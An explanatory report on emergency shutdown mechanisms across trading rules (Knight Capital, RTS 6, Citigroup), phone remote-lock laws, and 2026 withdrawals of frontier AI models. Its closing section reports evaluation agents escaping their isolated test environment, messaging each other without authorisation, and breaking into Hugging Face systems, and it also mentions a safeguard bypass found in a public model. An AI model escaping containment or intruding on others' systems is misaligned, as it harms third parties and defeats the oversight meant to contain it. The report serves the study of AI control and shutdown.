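A trading firm's software can mistakenly buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares in less than an hour. The United States therefore requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and the European Union also requires trading firms to be able to cancel every outstanding order at once. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares, was already subject to the American rule when its software malfunctioned in 2012, but it still took about 45 minutes to stop the software.

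### Why regulators wanted checks before trading

Ordinary investors must send orders to a stock exchange through a broker that has access. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers' computers send orders under the broker's identification code without the broker checking them. Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share trading, compared this to lending a car to an unlicensed friend and letting the friend drive alone (Langton, 2010, *SEC bans ‘unfiltered’ access to markets*). On November 3, 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 to end the practice (SEC, 2010).

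The rule also covers brokers' own trading, because their software can fail too. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that errors in automated orders compound quickly and can spread from one firm to others. A firm that could lose its own money has good reason to be careful, but part of the harm falls on other investors who trade at prices distorted by the errors.

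### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on total exposure. The broker must also reject an order that looks like a mistake because its price or size is out of range or because it seems to duplicate an earlier one. Sending a bad order and then trying to cancel it, a method called "chase and cancel", does not satisfy the rule because someone might accept the order first.

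These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may use software written by an independent company, but only the broker may change the settings, so that a customer cannot raise its own limit. The broker must be able to make these changes in real time. The rule makes a narrow exception for some legal checks, which a broker may assign by contract to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better. Even then, the first broker remains responsible.

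At least once a year, the broker has to review how well the controls work, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply with the rule. The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access and lets the broker choose which controls to use. It does not explicitly require a switch that stops a whole trading system. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011, and the rest that November.

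### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure to Power Peg, a function in SMARS that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the program sent orders for 100 at a time. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought and stopped at 1,000. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would send orders for 100 shares indefinitely.

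In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or yes-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. As a result, the same flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

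The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight staff before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The emails referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

In the 45 minutes after trading began at 9:30, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

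Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Returning to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, so orders reaching those servers activated it too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

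### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Knight had several controls against mistaken orders, but nearly all of them acted before an order reached SMARS. The firm had no adequate check on the orders leaving SMARS, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered it.

The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have acted within the first second. An automatic block set at $2 billion would still have stopped the trading after about 14 minutes.

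Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw positions growing when the market opened, but because the account also held shares from other sources, they could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so its users had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It had the technical ability to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups already used strategies that shut down when they breached set limits on profit and loss. But Knight had not added such limits to SMARS, and its staff tried to repair the program while it was still running.

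A legal duty to have a switch would therefore have been too narrow. Someone also has to detect the fault in time, have the authority to stop the system before anyone knows the cause, and have rehearsed the shutdown. This applies to any software that runs on many machines, including a hosted AI model. A provider's shutdown command could miss a server, as Knight's update did, so the provider would need a separate way to confirm that every copy had stopped.

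### What the chief executive certified

Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate. The SEC found it defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The wording was accidental, and the chief executive had not noticed it and believed that Knight was compliant. Eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake believed the same.

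Knight's certificate would have been false if it had been worded correctly. When the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In later reviews, staff disagreed about whether they had to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not look more widely at whether its systems could send mistaken orders.

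Certification gives an executive a personal reason to ask questions, but its value depends on the evidence behind it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. Similarly, an AI developer's certificate that it can shut down its model would be worth more if it had to include the date and result of the last shutdown drill.

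The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule and required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the failure had already cost the firm. A larger penalty might not have changed much, because the condition G > p × F describes someone who weighs the gain from a bypass against the risk. Knight had not recognized the danger, and skipping a second check of eight servers would have saved it almost nothing.

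### The EU's kill functionality

European rules are more specific about stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms. Article 12 requires them to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use.

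ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, allows a kill switch to be a combination of switches and procedures suited to the firm's systems, rather than a single button. But ESMA also says in *Kill functionality* (2017) that one decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw all of its orders at once, or any group of them. A firm would presumably fail this test if each of its trading desks had to agree to a halt.

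Cancelling orders would have helped Knight little while SMARS kept sending new ones, and it could not have reversed completed trades. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or trading system itself. Several of its other duties correspond closely to what went wrong at Knight:

| Problem at Knight | Duty under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the update | A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live |
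| SMARS repeated orders without limit | The system disables itself after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Staff ignored the warning emails | Monitoring systems produce alerts within five seconds |
| Staff could not trace the positions | The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order |
| Staff had no guidance on disconnecting | The firm has a policy on using the kill functionality and trains staff in its emergency plans |

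RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have access to the kill functionality or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk-control function that does not report to that trader must monitor trading in real time. Firms must periodically test their emergency contact channels, including those for use outside trading hours.

Every year, a firm must assess its own compliance and write a validation report, which its internal auditors check (if it has any) and its senior management approves. It must also test whether its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy trading. The tests use twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months.

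Firms must run these stress tests without affecting live trading. This protects the market, but a separate test system can miss faults that exist only in the live one. If Knight had tested SMARS on eight correctly updated servers, it would have found nothing wrong. A separate duty to test emergency plans every year, including plans for shutting down an algorithm, could help if firms carry out the steps on their live systems.

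### The risk of stopping abruptly

Stopping a trading system can itself cause harm. Suppose a firm buys $500,000 of shares on one exchange and intends to sell them immediately on another. If someone activates the kill switch between the two trades, the firm is left holding the shares, and a 3 percent fall in their price costs it $15,000. A firm that trades hundreds of stocks this way could be left with hundreds of such positions. Automated firms also do much of the trading in the most active markets, so if a large one stops trading without warning, prices may swing more sharply and other investors may suffer.

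RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan for the halt. They must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading and must have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. ESMA suggests gradual procedures. A firm can also choose to cancel only some of its orders, so it can stop one faulty algorithm while others continue to reduce the firm's risk. This is similar to the controlled (category 1) stop on a factory machine.

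Under the rules, firms decide when a fault is serious enough for an immediate halt. That decision depends largely on whether the software is reducing the firm's exposure or adding to it. Knight Capital would have been left with unwanted shares whenever it stopped, but if its positions had grown at a steady pace, it would have held about $740 million after five minutes, compared with $6.65 billion after 45.

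### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A later failure in London shows that a firm with many more controls can still miss an error. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the order through the bank's systems.

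At 8:56 a.m. the trader saw a pop-up window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, which a trader could override, and the trader overrode all of them. "Hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. Another control stopped $7 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day.

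Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 percent below its previous close. The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the orders at 9:10, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million. Less than 1 percent of the $189 billion had gone through, partly because the algorithm worked slowly and partly because other controls had suspended many of the orders.

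The cancellation worked once someone used it, but the monitoring teams had not prompted it. One team, short of staff on a British public holiday, had handed its duties to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk did not act on 284 alerts. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates the bank's financial soundness, a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. This team did not email the desk until 20 minutes after the trader had canceled everything, and it waited four hours before following up.

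Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and that limit would have blocked the whole order. The London desk had no such limit. The bank had also tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them, so it could miss gaps between them.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, notes that this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Unlike Knight's penalty, the fines together exceeded the trading loss. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

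### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

More recent reviews suggest that most firms now have the required controls but do not always manage them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not established who was responsible for them, some compliance staff understood them poorly, and some firms' annual self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved.

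The review relied on the firms' documents and data, and on meetings with them. Its published findings do not mention the kill functionality, so they reveal little about how quickly these firms could stop trading in an emergency.

EU regulators carried out their own review in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices two years earlier. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built in checks before each trade but that their practices differed and were "not always robust". The non-binding briefing recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of small orders with the original order, to catch the kind of endless loop that caused Knight's losses.

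ESMA also warns about algorithms that adjust themselves or use AI, because many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. When a firm uses an algorithm from an outside supplier, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or end its trading without the supplier's consent. A company whose agents run on another provider's AI model could ask for the same right over those agents.

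## Remote locks on stolen phones

A phone's maker can often prevent anyone from using it after it is stolen, even if the thief erases its memory or ships it abroad. California and Minnesota passed laws in 2014 requiring smartphones to support a remote lock. Apple had already introduced one voluntarily, and thefts in several cities began falling before either law took effect.

### The case for a lock and the industry's objections

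The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) sets out both sides of the debate over SB 962. San Francisco's district attorney, who sponsored the bill, reported that smartphone thefts made up 60 percent of robberies in the city. Thieves could erase a phone and resell it for hundreds of dollars. State senator Mark Leno, who wrote the bill, argued that penalties for theft were already serious but that police could not keep up with the number of cases. In the condition G > p × F, Leno wanted to reduce G, the thief's gain, because raising p was too difficult.

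A thief usually cannot tell whether a phone has its lock turned on, so each owner's protection depends partly on what other owners do. If a working phone sells for $400 and a locked one for $50, a stolen phone is worth $330 on average when 20 percent of phones are locked, $120 when 80 percent are, and about $68 when 95 percent are. The Assembly committee compared this effect to herd immunity, which can require vaccinating 80 to 95 percent of a population. Supporters of the bill doubted that a voluntary feature would reach enough phones.

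Motorola, Nokia, Huawei, Sprint, T-Mobile and the wireless industry's trade group, CTIA, opposed the bill. A coalition argued in a letter that a compulsory lock would remove customers' choice and raise privacy, safety and free-speech concerns, and that separate state rules would cause problems for manufacturers. It also said there was no proof that the lock would deter more theft than the industry's own measures, such as databases of stolen phones. The coalition objected that the lock would permanently disable phones, although the bill as amended in June let owners reverse it.

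By then the two sides disagreed less about the technology than about whether the law should require it. Sixteen companies, including several of the bill's opponents, had promised to put a free lock on new models sold in the United States from July 2015, the date set in the bill. SB 962 fell two votes short in the state Senate, then passed there two weeks later. The broadcaster NDTV reported that amendments made between the votes removed tablets from the bill and ended Apple's and Microsoft's opposition.

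### What the two laws required

The final text of California's SB 962 (California Code, 2017) is much more specific than Minnesota's law (Minnesota Legislature, *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*). Both apply to smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015.

| | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Lock present at sale | Required | Optional if the buyer can download one |
| What it must disable | Calls, texts, web browsing and apps | Not specified |
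| Resistance to a reset | Must survive a factory reset or a return to older software | Not specified |
| Set-up | Phone must prompt the owner to turn the lock on | Not specified |
| Owner's right to opt out | At any time | Not specified |
| Cost to the buyer | Not specified | Must be free |
| Penalty | $500 to $2,500 per phone | None stated |

Under the California law, a locked phone must also stay off wireless networks until an authorized user reactivates it. But the law does not require the lock to block emergency calls or public warnings. Only the owner, or someone the owner chooses, may turn the lock off. According to the Assembly committee, this right to opt out was for people who did not want the location tracking that came with some locks.

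The committee described the lock as active by default unless the owner opted out. The law as enacted requires only a prompt to turn it on, which is weaker because an owner in a hurry can decline.

The penalty applies to shops that knowingly sell a phone without a compliant lock, and only public prosecutors can sue. If someone hacks the lock, the shop is liable only if the maker had warned the shop that no fix was possible. The law does not require anyone to test the locks, and it exempts models introduced before 2015 that cannot reasonably be adapted.

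MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) cites the journalist Sean Hollister, who immediately criticized Minnesota's law as toothless because a phone could comply without having a kill switch. The law was stricter on resale, requiring dealers in used phones to record each seller's identity, photograph the seller and pay by mailed check or electronic transfer. A dealer who deliberately broke these rules committed a crime.

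### How the lock works

Apple's version, Activation Lock, turns on when the owner sets up Find My, the company's tracking feature. Apple's *Activation Lock security* and an older Apple support page describe a sequence that a thief cannot avoid by erasing the phone:

1. When the owner turns on Find My, Apple records the owner's account on its activation servers and links it to that particular phone.
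2. A thief erases the phone, which then has to go through set-up again.
3. After joining a Wi-Fi network, the phone asks an Apple server for an activation certificate.
4. The server finds the owner's account linked to the phone's hardware identifier, and the phone asks for that account's password.
5. Without the password the server issues no certificate, and set-up cannot continue.

Each part depends on the others. If the phone held the only record of its owner, a reset would delete it. If a thief could change the identifier, the server would treat the phone as a different one. If the phone's software could finish set-up without a certificate, the record on the server would have no effect.

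Blacklisting, an older method, lacks the compulsory check with the maker. Every phone has a 15-digit serial number, the IMEI, which it sends to the mobile network when it is switched on. Networks can refuse service to phones whose numbers are on a list of stolen phones. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, explains why this did not stop the trade in stolen phones. A 2012 industry count found only eight countries where every network shared its list daily through the international database. The main destinations for stolen phones had little or no blacklisting. Thieves could also reprogram the IMEI, and one study estimated that 5 to 8 percent of phones in use in Britain had a changed one.

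Activation Lock can inconvenience lawful owners too. Apple says that people who cannot recover their account or password may be unable to reactivate their own phones, and that its technicians cannot repair a phone while Find My is on. But most owners rarely notice the lock, unlike drivers with seat-belt interlocks, who had to buckle up every time before the car would start.

### Whether thefts fell

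In February 2015, officials in three cities announced large falls in theft since Apple introduced the lock in September 2013. NDTV reported that iPhone thefts had dropped by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York within 12 months, and that smartphone thefts in London had halved. SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of “kill switch”* gives the same percentages for the two American cities but says they cover January 2013 to December 2014. If that is right, some of the decline may have happened before Apple introduced the lock.

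The officials who released the figures had campaigned for kill-switch laws. They included New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman, London Mayor Boris Johnson and San Francisco District Attorney George Gascón, whose office had sponsored SB 962. Their figures cannot show that the laws worked, because neither law applied to any phone until July 2015. Apple's lock was also optional at first. Apple made it the default only in September 2014, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site.

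A more careful analysis found a smaller effect. *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014), a report by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, examined London police records up to January 5, 2014. It estimated that iPhone thefts had fallen by 3 to 15 a day more than expected from the existing trend, a statistically significant difference. Thieves took almost 100,000 phones in London in 2013, and about half of the phones stolen in the period studied were iPhones, or roughly 140 a day. The estimated effect was therefore about 2 to 11 percent. However, the estimate covered less than four months, and many owners had probably not yet turned the lock on.

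The Home Office also tried to measure which phones thieves chose deliberately. It compared each model's share of thefts where the thief could pick a target, such as snatchings, with its share of thefts such as burglaries, where the phone was probably taken along with other things. The iPhone 5 was the most targeted model, followed by the 5C and 5S, which had gone on sale with the new software. Thieves evidently were not yet avoiding phones that might be locked. But London police had intelligence that stolen iPhones were selling for less, which supports the idea that the lock reduced the gain from theft.

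Police were also using other methods. London's force began extra patrols in theft hotspots in February 2013, seven months before the lock arrived. San Francisco's transit agency reported a 77 percent fall in smartphone thefts after a $1 million federal grant paid for more officers. Thieves may also have switched brands. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) reports that in San Francisco, Samsung thefts rose by 12 percent while iPhone thefts fell by 38 percent, though iPhones remained by far the most stolen.

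Results elsewhere were mixed. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* cites police figures collected by the Wall Street Journal. iPhone thefts fell by 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin but rose by 32 percent in Seattle. The same phones were on sale everywhere, so the changes should have been more alike if the lock alone had caused them.

National figures for the United States are too poor to settle the matter. Consumer Reports' survey found a third fewer thefts in 2014 than in 2013, but the Benton Institute's *Smartphone thefts are way down. Here's why* notes that the magazine had changed its method. The 2013 survey estimated 3.1 million victims. The Federal Communications Commission estimated only that thefts in 2014 considerably exceeded one million, and International Business Times reports that this estimate was extrapolated from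 21 police departments.

Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?* reports that in 2017 Gascón credited the California law with a 50 percent fall in San Francisco's smartphone robberies since their 2013 peak. But the officials had announced that these robberies were already down 27 percent by the end of 2014, so about half of the decline came before the law applied.

The laws may still have influenced manufacturers before they took effect. Google and Microsoft promised to add kill switches after Minnesota passed its law, and Apple turned its lock on by default a month after California's governor signed SB 962. The evidence supports a modest effect from the lock itself, but it doesn't show how much the laws added to what companies would have done anyway.

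### How thieves adapted

A locked phone still has a screen, a camera and other parts worth selling. 9to5Mac mentions that eBay auctions of locked iPhones attracted people who wanted parts or thought they could defeat the lock. Commsrisk, a news site about risks in telecommunications, reported that thieves could sometimes reactivate a disabled phone by reinstalling its software.

Thieves can also get around the lock by tricking the owner. The server accepts the right password from anyone, so thieves send fake messages saying the missing phone has been found and asking the owner to sign in. Apple's lost mode can make this easier, because owners can display a contact number on the locked screen for a finder to call, and thieves can use that number too.

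Organized groups also ship phones abroad in bulk. Export gets around a national blacklist but not Activation Lock, which works wherever someone tries to activate the phone. Export also takes phones to places where buyers may want the parts or where police are unlikely to trace the phones. Some legitimate buyers began refusing locked phones. Farrell describes a Canadian recycling firm that bought used phones by mail and would not pay for an Apple device unless the seller had removed the owner's account. Farrell still thought such firms made it easy to sell stolen goods, and warned that hackers might overcome any lock that owners could reverse.

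Most of these adaptations let thieves profit from phones they could not use. Makers kept control of phones in strangers' hands because the hardware and a central server enforced the lock and the lawful owner wanted it to work. Even with those advantages, control over the phone did not guarantee a lasting fall in theft. A file of AI model weights, by contrast, has no hardware identifier and can run without contacting a server.

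### Britain's dispute over worldwide blocking

London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*. Activation locks had been standard for years by then, but the total was only about a fifth below the Home Office's figure for 2013. The two counts may not cover exactly the same offenses. The UK government acknowledged that thefts were rising again and called manufacturers to a summit on new ways to disrupt the illegal market.

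In 2025, police and members of Parliament pressed Apple and Google to block phones reported stolen from their online services worldwide. A British network already had to block a stolen phone within 24 hours of the owner's report, and the other British networks had to do so within 48 hours, but the phone could still connect to networks abroad. A worldwide block would also cover phones whose owners had never turned on a lock.

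Apple objected that fraudsters could abuse the system. Someone could sell a phone, report it stolen and then demand money from the buyer to withdraw the report. Activation Lock avoids this problem if the buyer checks that the seller has removed their account from the phone. A block based on reports to police or networks would need a reliable way to correct false reports.

*Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (The News International, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Apple and London's Metropolitan Police were sharing data on whether stolen phones reconnected to mobile networks, and that police considered this a significant reason for an 18 percent fall in iPhone thefts over a year. *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (Carey, 2026) reports that thefts had halved in one hotspot after a two-year police campaign.

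Thefts of all phones fell at a similar rate, so it is hard to credit Apple's changes in particular. London had 39,793 phone thefts and robberies from January to August 2026, 19 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Mobile UK, which represents the network operators, credited the police. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) describes an operation with more than 700 arrests in one month, though most of the year's decline came before it.

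### Limits on official use

A system that can disable a thief's phone could also disable a protester's. Californians had a recent reason to worry about this, because in August 2011 the Bay Area's rail operator, BART, cut mobile service in several San Francisco stations to hinder a protest. BART later supported SB 962.

The law therefore restricts official use of the lock. Under the California Code, any request by a government agency to use the lock to interrupt communications falls under section 7908 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which generally requires a judge's order except in emergencies. A shutdown requirement for AI could include a similar clause, so that the ability to stop a model would not give every agency the authority to use it.

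California's restriction applies only to requests under its own law, but Apple's activation servers handle phones worldwide. A foreign government could demand that Apple lock a critic's phone, and Apple's response would depend on that country's laws and the company's willingness to refuse.

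## Frontier models stopped or withdrawn in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models worldwide after the U.S. government restricted who could use them. In July, OpenAI shut down an internal research model whose agents had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Neither company was acting under a shutdown requirement, but both already had the technical means to stop their models.

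### The export-control order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the White House.

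Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which govern what goods and technologies may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a license for particular exports and takes effect immediately.

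Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Commerce's two legal grounds. They were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". It also cites an export-control expert who said Commerce had never before used its power under the 2018 act to impose interim controls.

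It is doubtful that these laws cover a hosted model, because its users never receive the weights. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill to extend export controls to remote access was still before Congress. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the weights fit export law best, but a control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not ordinary users.

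The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak because export rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later.

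A shutdown requirement would have changed little on June 12, because Anthropic could already switch the models off. The dispute was over whether it should. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws. It later tested several older, weaker models and found that all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

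### How quickly access ended

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outage-tracking sites preserved the notices that followed. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Anthropic's notice, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has one from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which also sold access to the models. The note-taking service Notion and the web host Netlify, which had built Fable 5 into their products, posted theirs later, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026).

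| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce letter arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. (assuming the notice used UTC) | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
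| 11:04 p.m. | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
| June 13, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify announces that requests to Fable 5 are failing |

Public access therefore ended within about four and a half hours of the letter, and seven and a half hours after the deadline in the afternoon call. These times do not show how fast Anthropic could stop a model in an emergency, because its executives were still arguing with officials for part of the day, and the time on a status notice is when someone posted it, which may be well before or after the last server stopped responding.

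The letter's threat of penalties raised F, so the condition for defiance to be worthwhile, G > p × F, probably no longer held. Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials asked, but did once it faced criminal penalties. Detection was also almost certain, because anyone with an account could check whether Fable 5 was still available.

### What the order did not reach

The order barred foreign nationals but did not require a shutdown. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice. Similarly, a provider that can suspend individual accounts may be unable to carry out a narrow order if it lacks the information needed to determine which accounts to suspend.

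The order, as reported, did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop running the models internally. Only employees who were citizens or permanent residents could lawfully continue to use them. Anthropic must have kept the weights, since it restored access the day after the government lifted the controls. Its other models remained available throughout.

Some access to Mythos continued even outside the company. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that American security firms could still use it and that a European agency could not. If these firms were using Mythos 5, the withdrawal was narrower than Anthropic had announced, though still consistent with the order. If they had an earlier version, the order may not have covered it. An inspector would need to find out which version each customer was using, which is much harder than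 checking whether a public model is down.

### Customers and the terms of restoration

Customers who had prepared a substitute model had the least disruption. Notion switched its customers' agents from Fable 5 to an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, while requests through Netlify failed.

The withdrawal also took a useful tool from people who defend computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, complaining in a letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). *Deployment Corrections* had proposed keeping a list of safety-critical customers for this situation, and the government did something similar two weeks into the withdrawal. A second government letter, dated June 26 and described in Axios'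 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Access through AWS, Google and Microsoft was to follow as soon as possible. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

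Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to some future models, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and computing for joint research. It described these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which the government had demanded, but they went well beyond repairing one fault. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

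Rozenshtein criticized the order for having no standards and for resting on disputed facts. The order may also have been politically motivated, since the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year for refusing some military uses of its models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

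### The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

The second case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, played a smaller part.

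OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give these dates:

| Date | Detection and containment |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees unauthorized messages between agents and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff take a compromised internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
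| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running |
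| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work using this family of research models has shut down, and the weights are locked |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main research model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another model from the same family and shuts it down |

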